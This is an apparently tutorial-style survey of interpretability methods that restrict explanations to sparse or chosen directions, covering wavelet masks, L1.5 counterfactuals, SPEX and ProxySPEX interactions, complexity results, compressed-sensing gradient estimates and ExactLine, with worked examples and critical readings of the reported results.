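For the AGOP, let y = Ax be the new coordinates, where A is an invertible matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to y is the inverse transpose of A times the gradient with respect to x. The matrix C therefore becomes

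C_y = A⁻ᵀ C A⁻¹

The inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself, so C_y = ACAᵀ. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as C, and its eigenvectors are the old ones written in the new coordinates. Rescaling doesn't have this property. Suppose the analyst measures x₂ in units ten times larger. A step of one new unit is then ten old units, and the derivative with respect to x₂ rises from 1 to 10. With independent standard normal inputs in the original units, the results are:

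| | Original units | x₂ in units ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 5, 1, 1, 0 | 104, 1, 1, 0 |
| Top eigenvector (not scaled to length 1) | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 10, 0, 0) |
| The same direction in original units | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 100, 0, 0) |
| Direction with eigenvalue 0, in original units | (1, −2, 0, 0) | (1, −2, 0, 0) |

With x₂ in larger units, the top direction changes x₂ fifty times as much as x₁, whereas before it changed x₁ twice as much as x₂. If x₃ had the larger units instead, its eigenvalue would be 100 and the top eigenvector would point along x₃ alone.

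The direction with eigenvalue 0 still has eigenvalue 0 after any change of units, because changing units doesn't change whether a step affects the output. The number of non-zero eigenvalues also stays the same. Claims about which combinations of inputs don't affect a model's output are therefore safer than claims about which combination matters most.

Dividing each input by its standard deviation makes the result independent of the original units but dependent on the data. If x₂ varies ten times as much among one hospital's patients as among another's, the two hospitals would get the two columns above for the same model, because their patients differ. That may be what they want, since an input that varies more can account for more of the variation in the output.

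### Pixels, patches and wavelets

A change to an image looks simple when it alters few coordinates, so which changes look simple depends on the basis. In a row of 1,024 pixels, evenly brightening the left half changes 512 pixel values, while brightening a single pixel changes one. The Haar wavelet basis describes the same row by its average and by differences between neighbouring blocks at ten scales, from the two halves of the row down to pairs of single pixels. In this basis, brightening the left half changes only two coefficients, the average and the difference between the halves, while brightening a single pixel changes 11, the average and one difference at each scale.

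Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, use this to explain image classifiers. Their method, CartoonX, writes the picture as a list of wavelet coefficients h and looks for a mask s, with entries between 0 and 1, that minimises

average of d(f(x), f(x̃)) + λ‖s‖₁

Here x̃ is the picture rebuilt from the coefficients s·h + (1 − s)·v, where v is random noise, and d measures how much the output has changed. CartoonX's mask keeps the few coefficients that are enough to preserve the classifier's output, much like a sufficient input subset. Image compression instead keeps the coefficients that best preserve the picture.

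The same formula works in any basis, and Kolek and colleagues suggest choosing the basis to match the question. For example, frequencies suit questions about the smooth part of a sound, and wavelets suit those about the piecewise smooth part of a picture. The coordinates can also be nonlinear. In one of their illustrations, a hypothetical classifier takes two numbers. Randomising either number changes the output considerably, so no mask that keeps only one works well. In polar coordinates, randomising the distance from the origin barely changes the output, so the angle alone explains the decision.

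They chose wavelets because pixel masks tend to be jittery, scattered dots. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) makes the same case and calls the wavelet explanations more interpretable overall. Smooth masks also avoid the jitter, but according to Kolek and colleagues they blur edges, and a smoothness penalty adds another setting to tune. LIME's patches are large enough to see, but an algorithm outlines them before the model runs, so if a classifier relies on half a patch, the explanation has to include all of it.

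Kolek and colleagues report that CartoonX preserves the output better than other methods with fewer coefficients. This supports wavelets as a compact way to describe the information that the classifier's output depends on. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are readable, because one coarse coefficient, unlike one pixel, can affect half the picture. The tidy appearance isn't evidence about the classifier, since a picture made from a few wavelets will look like a cartoon whatever the classifier relies on.

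The choice of noise also affects the result. CartoonX replaces the masked coefficients with noise that matches the average and spread of coefficients at the same scale. It doesn't use a generative model to fill them in realistically, because such a model might always add a car beside a traffic light. Nobody could then tell whether the mask had left out the car because it was unimportant or because the model could restore it.

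### A norm between L1 and L2

A small change in pixels can also be meaningless to a viewer because the classifier responds to patterns that people cannot see. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched within a fixed distance of the original image for the one that a network most confidently assigns to a chosen class. For an ordinary network, the search reached high confidence without adding any visible feature of that class, producing an adversarial example, which is an input altered to exploit the network's weaknesses. The researchers therefore used networks trained to resist such attacks, for which the search had to add recognisable features.

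The way they measured distance also affected how the picture changed. Limiting the L1 distance changed a few isolated pixels to extreme, unnatural colours, while limiting the L2 distance spread the change over the whole picture, including the background. They settled on the L1.5 norm, which raises the absolute changes to the power 1.5 before adding them up.

One step on a linear approximation shows the effect of the norm. If g is the gradient and the limit is on the Lp norm with p greater than 1, the best step changes input i in proportion to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), with the sign of gᵢ. For p = 2 the step is proportional to the gradient, and for p = 1.5 it is proportional to the square of each gradient entry, with the sign kept. In the worked example at (0, 0, 3, 0), the gradient is (2, 1, 0, 3). The L1 step changes only x₄, while the L1.5 step has proportions (4, 1, 0, 9). The L1.5 norm concentrates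 the change on the inputs with the steepest effects but still changes those with smaller effects, so the pictures that Boreiko and colleagues call sparse are not strictly sparse.

Common methods for this kind of search repeatedly project the picture back to within the permitted distance, but no efficient projection exists for L1.5. The researchers instead adapted the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At each iteration, it solves the linear problem above, with the extra condition that pixel values stay valid, and moves part of the way towards the solution.

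They then showed the pictures to 18 machine-learning researchers, who could tick any of three descriptions for each. The last two rows of the table give the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones, so lower is better.

| | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Adds meaningful features of the class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
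| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |
| FID, network fine-tuned to resist attacks in several norms | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| FID, network trained to resist L2 attacks only | 27.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 |

L1 is clearly the worst. The advantage of L1.5 over L2 is smaller, and on the network trained only against L2 attacks, L2 has the lower FID. The best norm therefore depends partly on how the network was trained. The comparison also depends on the distance allowed in each norm, which the researchers set by hand. They report p = 0.02 for the difference in realism between L1.5 and L2. A gap of 4.4 percentage points gives that value only with more than a thousand ratings, so they must have treated the ratings as independent. The same 18 people gave those ratings, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

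The pictures did expose a real fault. When the search tried to make a picture look more like a Granny Smith apple, it added a watermark, because watermarks were overrepresented in the ImageNet training pictures for that class. Boreiko and colleagues showed that other ImageNet classifiers had the same weakness. That check was important because the robust network was only 57.5% accurate on ImageNet, so findings from it might not apply to more accurate networks.

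### Text as a set of switches

For text, each unit is either present or masked, as in LIME. A unit can be a word, a sentence or a whole document, and this choice determines which interactions can appear. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the praise comes from the two words together. If the units were sentences, this interaction could not appear, because both words would be in the same unit.

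With n units there are 2ⁿ masked versions of a text, and a model's output on all of them can be written as a sum of interactions. Let zᵢ be 1 if unit i is present and −1 if it is masked. The Fourier expansion is

f(z) = Σ F(S) · Π zᵢ

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the units and the product over the members of S. The coefficient F(S) is the average of f(z) · Π zᵢ over all 2ⁿ versions. Nothing is lost, because there are as many coefficients as versions.

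If the four inputs of the worked example can only be 1 or −1, the function 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄ is already written as its Fourier expansion. Three of the 16 coefficients are non-zero: 2 for {x₁}, 1 for {x₂} and 1 for the interaction {x₃, x₄}.

Even this count depends on the coordinates. One can also describe each unit with a switch bᵢ that is 1 when the unit is present and 0 when it is masked. A product of switches is 1 only when all its units are present, so these products form a basis of AND conditions, called the Möbius basis. The table compares the two bases for the function above and for the earlier case with input (1.5, 1, 2, 2), where masking sets an entry to 0.

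| | Fourier basis | AND basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of 1 or −1 | 2z₁ + z₂ + z₃z₄ | −2 + 4b₁ + 2b₂ − 2b₃ − 2b₄ + 4b₃b₄ |
| (1.5, 1, 2, 2), masked to 0 | 3 + 1.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₃z₄ | 3b₁ + b₂ + 4b₃b₄ |

Each function has three terms in one basis and six in the other. The AND basis is more compact when units have a joint effect only if all of them are present, but Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier basis because it handles noise better. A Fourier coefficient averages over every masked version of the input, so independent errors mostly cancel. An AND coefficient for four units adds and subtracts 16 individual outputs without averaging, so its error is four times that of a single output. Kang and colleagues found that this larger error made an earlier algorithm, which searched the AND basis, fail in practice. They search in the Fourier basis, then convert the result to AND interactions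 if a reader wants them.

### How SPEX finds the interactions

A 1,000-word input has about 8 trillion sets of up to five words, too many to test one by one. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) avoids listing them by choosing which units to mask so that a few large interactions can be separated. A small example of its first step, using the function with inputs of 1 or −1, needs only four runs.

| Inputs set to −1 | Output |
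|---|---|
| none | 4 |
| x₁ and x₃ | −2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | −2 |

A Fourier transform of these four outputs adds and subtracts them in four patterns and divides each total by 4, which gives 0, 2, 1 and 1. Each result is the sum of four of the 16 original coefficients. Here no sum contains more than one non-zero coefficient, so 2, 1 and 1 are the non-zero coefficients themselves. The next step is to find which interaction each one belongs to. The last 1, for example, could be the coefficient of {x₃}, {x₃, x₄}, {x₁, x₂} or {x₁, x₂, x₄}.

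To find out, we repeat the four runs with x₄ flipped, which reverses the sign of every coefficient whose interaction includes x₄. The last sum changes from 1 to −1, which rules out {x₃} and {x₁, x₂}. Flipping x₁ instead leaves the sum at 1, which rules out {x₁, x₂, x₄}, so the interaction must be {x₃, x₄}.

SPEX does the same on a larger scale:

1. **Masking.** Draw a random pattern that generates 2ᵇ masked versions of the text. In the main tests, b = 8, which gives 256 versions. Do this three times with different patterns, then repeat all the runs with various sets of units flipped.
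2. **Transform.** Take the Fourier transform of each batch of outputs. This sorts all 2ⁿ coefficients into 256 bins per pattern and adds up those in the same bin.
3. **Decoding.** Use the changes of sign to identify the interaction in each bin. Flipping the units one at a time would take 1,000 flips for 1,000 words. SPEX instead chooses the sets to flip from a BCH code, which engineers developed to correct errors in digital messages, and needs only about 55. The decoder is guaranteed to succeed if the number of units in the interaction plus the number of misread signs is at most five.
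4. **Reconstruction.** Estimate the coefficient of each interaction found and subtract it from its bin in all three patterns. A bin that held two large coefficients may now hold only one, so decode again. Stop when no more bins can be decoded, and add the recovered terms together to get the surrogate model.

For inputs of 974 to 1,992 units, this takes 43,008 runs of the model. Setting b = 4 reduces this to 2,688 runs but leaves only 16 bins per pattern, so large coefficients collide more often.

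### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of variance (R²) that the surrogate explains on 10,000 new random masks per text. They tested DistilBERT, a small classifier, on film reviews, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. The table's "without interactions" column gives the better result from LIME and a method that fits one weight per unit to random masks.

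| Task and units | Number of units | SPEX | Without interactions | Terms SPEX found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 370 |
| Film reviews, words | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 114 |
| Film reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 77 |
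| DROP, words | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 36 |

SPEX does better in every row, so interactions clearly matter. On short inputs, methods that list every interaction do about as well. For HotpotQA questions with 32 to 63 sentences, one that lists all pairs scored 0.59 and SPEX scored 0.57. SPEX's main advantage is that it still works when there are too many interactions to list. But on the longest inputs it leaves 29% to 45% of the variance unexplained. The random masks remove about half the words, so these scores measure behaviour on badly damaged text.

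HotpotQA comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. The interactions that SPEX ranked highest contained more of the labelled sentences than those from other methods, and SPEX needed fewer runs to find them. In one case with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three labelled sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how far such labels can validate interactions, because the annotators marked text without saying which parts work together. The scoring rule has the same limitation, since it measures the share of labelled sentences in each interaction. A method that returned only single labelled sentences, and no interactions, would get a perfect score.

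In another test, Kang and colleagues asked models about a trolley that is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The text ends by warning that pulling it may strain someone who hasn't stretched. The Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the warning, although the warning is a reason to leave the lever alone. Deleting the warning raised accuracy to 20.8%. The scores correctly predicted the direction of the effect, even if most of the errors had some other cause.

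### Replacing most of the model runs with trees

Tens of thousands of runs per text are expensive for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number by assuming that interactions are hierarchical as well as few, so that when a set of units has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks.
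2. Train boosted decision trees to predict the output from the mask.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough to match the full set in their tests.
4. Refit those coefficients to the recorded outputs if that improves the predictions.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the model runs, on film reviews and on pictures with captions. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for the image model CLIP, because ProxySPEX also has to train trees. With few runs, the lasso did at least as well as SPEX, and ProxySPEX did better than both.

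Trees suit hierarchical functions because they choose one split at a time. In the masked version of the worked example, z₃ and z₄ each affect the output separately, so splitting on either improves the fit, and the tree can then find their interaction. In the version with inputs of 1 or −1, x₃x₄ averages zero on both sides of a split on x₃, so that split doesn't improve the fit at first and the tree may never make it. Butler and colleagues saw this weakness in a simulation, where trees did poorly on functions built from ten random five-way interactions with no lower-order terms.

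To check how common hierarchies are, they ran SPEX on 20 examples from the two tasks until its surrogate explained more than 90% of the variance. For each large interaction, they removed one unit at a time and counted how often the remaining set was also among the largest. The rate was always above 80%. On this measure, the masked version of the worked example scores 100% and the version with inputs of 1 or −1 scores 0%.

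Some of this hierarchy probably comes from the choice of basis. In the Fourier basis, a single AND condition on d units has equal coefficients for all 2ᵈ subsets of those units. For example, 4b₃b₄ expands to 1 + z₃ + z₄ + z₃z₄. A model that only checked whether two words were both present would therefore look perfectly hierarchical. The hierarchy is thus weak evidence that the model builds complex interactions out of simpler ones, though this doesn't undermine ProxySPEX, which only needs the pattern to exist.

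### Are there really only a few interactions?

The number of terms SPEX returns doesn't show whether the model is sparse, because with three patterns of 256 bins it produces a fairly short list for any model. The test is how well a short list predicts outputs that weren't used to find it. When there are too many large coefficients, most bins contain several, the signs no longer identify a single interaction, and decoding fails or finds the wrong one. Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail without sparsity. A low R² on new masks is a sign that this may have happened.

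For short inputs, researchers can check sparsity directly by running the model on every masked version. This is impractical for long texts because the number of versions doubles with every added unit. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) ran this check on language models and found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced the outputs with very little error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that most interactions were negligible. It cites an algorithm for the AND basis that needs computation roughly proportional to the number of units times the number of important interactions, though Kang and colleagues found that such a search was too sensitive to noise.

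Even a small percentage of the possible interactions can be too many for a person to read. With ten units, 5% of the interactions is about 51, and ProxySPEX keeps about 200 coefficients for a review. These numbers are small enough to compute with but far above a reader's limit of five to seven items. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single scores and call for better ways to display them.

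Two follow-ups from 2026 deal with models that are only approximately sparse. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) note that a surrogate of the wrong form stays wrong however many runs it learns from. They use ProxySPEX only to choose promising terms, then estimate Shapley values with a regression that converges to the right answer as the number of runs grows. The regression can leave out interactions between an even number of units because Shapley values don't depend on them. On a crime dataset with 101 inputs, the mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 5.3 for a tree surrogate alone. But leaving out even-sized interactions is safe only if Shapley values are all that is needed. In the worked example, x₃ and x₄ both have a Shapley value of zero when inputs are 1 or −1.

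Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, criticise ProxySPEX for converting its trees to the Fourier basis. Each leaf of a tree is a condition such as "x₃ present and x₄ absent", and a condition on d units becomes 2ᵈ Fourier terms. Deep trees produce so many coefficients that ProxySPEX has to discard most of them, which reduces accuracy. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates interaction scores directly from the leaves. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and ran on inputs with more than 1,000 features. Some of the models were themselves boosted trees, which favours a tree surrogate, but they found the same advantage on neural networks.

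ProxySHAP can also correct for the difference between the trees and the model, but the correction is noisy. Thies and colleagues recommend it when there are fewer than 30 units, or when the number of runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and k is the largest number of units in an interaction. Three-way interactions among 1,000 words would require far more than a million runs. For inputs that long, the scores therefore come from the trees alone, and their accuracy is limited by how well the trees fit the model.

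## What the restriction does to the search

Restricting directions leaves fewer to examine, but it can make the best one harder to find. A low-dimensional subspace makes the search easier. The sum of two directions in the subspace is also in the subspace, so the steepest one is the projection of the gradient onto it. Adding two sparse directions, however, can give a less sparse one. For example, a change to x₁ alone and a change to x₂ alone each affect one input, but their sum affects two. A search for the best sparse direction therefore has to compare separate sets of inputs.

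With no restriction, one backward pass through a neural network gives the gradient, and so the locally steepest direction. This takes about as much computation as a few runs of the model. With an exact limit of three features out of 1,000, there are 166,167,000 sets to compare. At a thousand runs per second, trying each set once takes about 46 hours, and trying every set of five takes about 260 years.

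A linear model doesn't need this search because each input contributes separately, so the best three inputs are the three with the largest individual effects. This rule fails when inputs interact. For f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄ at the origin, a ranking of single inputs puts x₃ and x₄ last because changing either one alone has no effect, even if changing both would have a large effect.

### How hard the exact problem is

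Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard several such searches are for models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no decision. One search looks for the fewest inputs that must change to reverse a decision. Another looks for the smallest sufficient reason, a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the others take. This requirement is stricter than the one Carter and colleagues set for sufficient subsets, which only have to preserve the decision when the other inputs are replaced by one fixed mask.

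| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many completions get a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

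A polynomial-time method takes a number of steps that grows as some fixed power of the size of the problem. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly, but no known method can always find one that quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists (P ≠ NP). For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder than both, and #P-complete problems are counting problems at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

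The first two rows differ because a proposed change to a network's input is easier to check than a sufficient reason. Checking the change takes one run of the network, while checking a sufficient reason means confirming that no combination of the remaining inputs alters the decision. With 30 inputs left, there are about a billion combinations. In a decision tree, one can easily find the smallest change by counting how many inputs would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite decision, then taking the lowest count. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, however, is NP-complete even for a tree, which people usually call interpretable.

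These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a particular trained network is hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this focus on the worst case as a limitation. Sparsity is also not the only source of difficulty, since proving that no change within a given distance alters a ReLU network's decision is NP-hard even if every input feature may change. The gradient avoids that problem only because it describes the effect of very small changes.

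### Explaining one decision or the whole model

A sufficient reason that must hold for all values of the other inputs can be very large. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a probabilistic version. Let v(S) be the probability that the decision stays the same when the inputs in S keep their values and the others vary. They look for a small S for which v(S) reaches a chosen threshold.

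For a single decision, adding an input to S can lower v(S). Suppose the four inputs of the worked example are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the model accepts an input if its output is at least 2. It accepts (1, 1, 1, −1), whose output is exactly 2. If x₁ and x₃ are fixed, the decision stays the same with probability 75%. Fixing x₄ as well lowers this to 50%, because x₃x₄ is then certain to be −1, which reduces the output. A search that adds or removes one input at a time can therefore stop at the wrong set.

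This cannot happen if v is averaged over all inputs, which gives a global explanation, one set of features for the whole model. In the example, the average is 81% for x₁ and x₃, and 88% when x₄ is added. The average measures how often two random inputs that match on S get the same decision. Adding a feature to S divides the inputs into finer groups, which can't lower the average agreement within groups.

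Bassan and colleagues use this to prove that, for global explanations, deleting features one at a time ends with a set from which no feature or group of features can be removed. The procedure takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, provided the probabilities come from a finite dataset. Such sets aren't unique, and for some functions their number grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features.

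Finding the smallest set takes stronger assumptions. If the features are also independent, a greedy search can find a global set that alters decisions often enough when changed and is at most about ln|D| times the size of the smallest such set, where |D| is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples that factor is about nine, so the guarantee still holds if the search returns 45 features when five would be enough. The guarantee is even looser for a sufficient set.

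For a single decision by a neural network or tree ensemble, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded approximation factor unless P = NP. This holds even if the dataset contains only one example, which amounts to using a fixed mask. The favourable results for global explanations are therefore of little use to a refused applicant who wants one decision explained.

### Models built to make the search easy

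Another way out is to choose a model without interactions. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks, each of which receives one input:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) finds the smallest sufficient set of inputs for a neural additive model when the other inputs may vary within a fixed distance of their actual values. It uses a verifier, a program that proves whether any permitted input would change the decision.

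1. For each input, find how far it can push the output towards the opposite decision by itself. The small networks are separate, so this can run in parallel.
2. Sort the inputs by this amount.
3. Fix the most influential ones and let the verifier check whether they are sufficient. A binary search finds the smallest number that is.

With 32 inputs, the last step takes about five checks of the whole model. A general network could need a check for each of the 2³² subsets. The table compares the method with greedy deletion, which removes one input at a time and keeps each removal that the verifier accepts. Each entry gives the average number of inputs and the time.

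| Dataset | New method | Deletion in a fixed order | Deletion ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0, 36 s | 16.6, 635 s | 16.3, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8, 133 s | 12.4, 474 s | 3.8, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6, 318 s | 15.6, 146 s | 9.5, 250 s |

On Breast Cancer, greedy deletion kept about four times as many inputs as necessary. The paper also claims that the new method saves substantial time. It did on two datasets, but on HELOC it was the slowest of the three methods.

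Bassan and colleagues then replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced test values for each input. This took five to seven seconds and gave even shorter explanations, averaging 2.7 inputs on CREDIT and 3.0 on HELOC. But only 31% of the explanations on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC were sufficient, because the test values missed narrow peaks and dips. A search that misses these can produce a short explanation by leaving out inputs that are needed.

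The sorting step requires the model to be additive. Adding an x₃x₄ term would make the influence of x₃ depend on x₄, so there would be no single order to search.

### Relaxation, greedy selection and random supports

For models with interactions, most methods use a shortcut that doesn't guarantee the optimum. One shortcut, L1 relaxation, replaces the limit on the number of changed inputs with an L1 penalty. If the model is linear, the relaxed problem is convex, so a standard solver finds its optimum. If the model is nonlinear, relaxation still removes the need to choose between sets of inputs, but the search can get stuck in a local optimum.

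In the worked example, raising x₁ by 10 from the origin takes the output from 0 to 20, and so does raising x₃ and x₄ by 4.47 each. The L1 penalty is 10 for the first change and 8.94 for the second, so the L1 optimum changes two inputs although changing one would be enough. A gradient search that starts at the origin won't find that optimum, because the slope along x₃ and x₄ is zero there. Starting from several random points makes finding it more likely.

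Greedy selection adds whichever input helps most, then the next, until it reaches the limit on how many inputs may change. Suppose two inputs may change and each may rise by at most 4. Starting from the origin, greedy selection takes x₁ and then x₂, for an output of 12. Raising x₃ and x₄ would have given 16. If each input may rise by 30, the greedy choice gives 90 and the best pair gives 900, so the greedy output can fall short of the best by an arbitrarily large factor.

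Greedy selection has guarantees when the objective is submodular, meaning that an input never adds more to a set than it would have added to a subset of it. The pair x₃ and x₄ violates this condition because x₄ adds nothing until x₃ has changed. The greedy choice of several directions in *GLOBE-CE* satisfies it because a direction covers fewer new people when more are already covered.

The backward search that Carter and colleagues use would find x₃ and x₄. But with 1,000 inputs, it takes about 500,000 runs of the model to get down to a pair, while a forward search takes about 2,000 to find one. The backward search also starts by changing every input at once, which can produce a very unusual combination of values.

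Random sampling of supports tries random sets of inputs and keeps the best. Its success depends on the share of sets that work, not on diminishing returns or gradients. If 1% of the possible supports work, about 300 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the model has 20 inputs or 20,000. If only one pair among 1,000 inputs works, the same chance takes about 1.5 million draws, three times as many as trying every pair once. Nobody knows the share of working supports in advance, so a failed random search is weak evidence that no sparse change exists.

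### When only the output is available

An auditor may be able to run a model but not compute its gradient. The simplest way to estimate the gradient is by finite differences, which takes one query on the original input and one more for each value in the input, with only that value changed slightly. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient takes 150,529 queries.

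A sparse gradient takes far fewer queries to estimate. Suppose that only one of 1,000 inputs matters. Raising all of them by a small amount measures that input's slope. Ten more queries each raise some inputs and lower the rest. Across these ten queries there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of ups and downs, enough to give each input its own. Given the sign of the slope, the signs of the ten changes in output identify the input that matters. Including one query with all inputs unchanged, this takes 12 queries instead of 1,001.

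Compressed sensing extends this to several inputs. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)*, draw m random directions z whose entries are all 1 or −1, and for each one compute

y = (f(x + δz) − f(x)) / δ

where δ is a small step. Each y is approximately the dot product of z with the gradient. An algorithm then looks for the gradient with at most s non-zero entries that best fits all m results. The number of directions grows as s·log(d/s), and Cai and colleagues say that a constant of about 1 usually works. If 100 of the image's 150,528 inputs matter, that is about 730 queries, roughly 200 times fewer than finite differences.

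The recovery works only if different sparse gradients give clearly different measurements. The usual condition is the restricted isometry property, which Ghosh and colleagues state as

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Ψz‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

for every vector z with at most s non-zero entries. Ψ is the matrix whose rows are the measurement directions, suitably scaled, and δₛ is a constant below 1. In words, measuring a sparse vector roughly preserves its length. Random directions of 1s and −1s very probably have this property once there are enough of them.

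Cai and colleagues also make assumptions about the function:

- The gradient is sparse, or at least compressible, which means that its entries shrink quickly when sorted by size.
- The second derivatives have a bounded total size. Each measurement changes every input, so the effects of curvature add up. In the worked example, a step of δ along (1, 1, 1, 1) from the origin gives y = 3 + δ, when the true slope is 3.
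- Any noise in the output is bounded. Dividing by δ magnifies the noise, so δ can't be made as small as one likes.

To support the first assumption, they sorted the gradient entries at 100 random points for a portfolio problem and for an attack on an ImageNet classifier, and the entries shrank quickly. For the classifier they looked only within a random 1,000-dimensional subspace, so the result is weaker evidence about the full image. They also found that gradients become less compressible as a search nears its optimum, so a value of s that works at the start may be too small later.

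Later methods adjust to this. The one in *Fully Adaptive Zeroth-Order Method for Minimizing Functions with Compressible Gradients* (2025) starts with a low guess for s, tests whether the estimated gradient is good enough, and doubles the guess if it isn't. *Gradient Compressed Sensing* (2024) describes an estimator that uses earlier answers to choose later queries. The number of queries it needs grows as s·log log(d/s), which hardly depends on d. The paper reports strong performance in experiments even when the assumed s is wrong or the gradient isn't sparse.

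Trying random dense directions until one points along the gradient would not work. In d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one averages 1/d. For the image, a typical cosine is therefore about 1/388, so moving along a random direction changes the output at about 0.25% of the steepest rate. The chance of a cosine above 0.1 is less than 1 in 10³²⁶.

A random single pixel value is no better on average than a random dense direction, because its squared cosine with the gradient also averages 1/d. But the squared cosine varies much more between pixel values. If 100 of the 150,528 values matter equally, about one in 1,500 has a cosine of 0.1 and the others have a cosine of zero. A search can test pixel values and keep the rare good ones, but testing dense directions gains little because they are all almost equally bad.

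Combining a few random dense directions doesn't solve the problem either. Ghosh and colleagues explain that gradient descent within a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k/d as much computation per step but about d/k times as many steps, so the total computation is about the same. A subspace reduces the total when it is chosen using information about the gradient, as active subspaces are from sampled gradients.

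### Exact answers on lines and planes

If the analyst chooses the direction in advance, the search becomes much simpler, and for many networks an exact description is possible. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning its output follows one linear formula until some unit switches on or off, and then follows another.

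Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, present ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every such piece along a line between two inputs. Their small example takes an applicant's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns a loan-approval score and an extra premium:

score = max(0, −1.7·age + income + 3)

premium = max(0, 2·age − 1.3·income + 3)

For example, someone might earn $30,000 at 20 and expect a steady rise to $50,000 at 30. Before the cut-off at zero, the first sum rises from −1 to 2 over those years, crossing zero at age 23.3, and the second falls from 4 to −2, crossing zero at 26.7. The score is therefore 0 until 23.3 and then rises steadily to 2, while the premium falls steadily to 0 at 26.7 and stays there. The two crossings divide the line into three straight pieces, which describe the network at every point on it, so no sampling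 is needed.

For a deeper network, ExactLine divides the line at the points where first-layer units switch, then treats each piece as a new line for the next layer. A network with l layers of d units can produce at most on the order of dˡ pieces. In practice, most units never switch along a given line, and the algorithm often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used exact analysis to study a network trained to steer aircraft away from collisions. Along one line of head-on approaches, they found a stretch, missed by evenly spaced samples, where the recommendation changed from a weak left turn to a strong one and back. By combining many lines, they also found that the network recommended a weak left turn towards another plane at some positions behind and to the left of the aircraft.

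They also used ExactLine to check the usual approximation of integrated gradients. With the recommended number of samples, its average error was 24% to 45% on three image classifiers. The exact calculation needed about 2,600 to 14,000 gradients per image, but averaging neighbouring samples (the trapezoidal rule) came within 5% with about 90 to 220, excluding a few difficult images.

Another test examined how far a gradient stays valid along lines from images to adversarial versions of them. The gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average, and these lines tended to cross more pieces than lines in random directions. So even a tiny step in a carefully chosen direction can leave the region where the starting gradient is valid.

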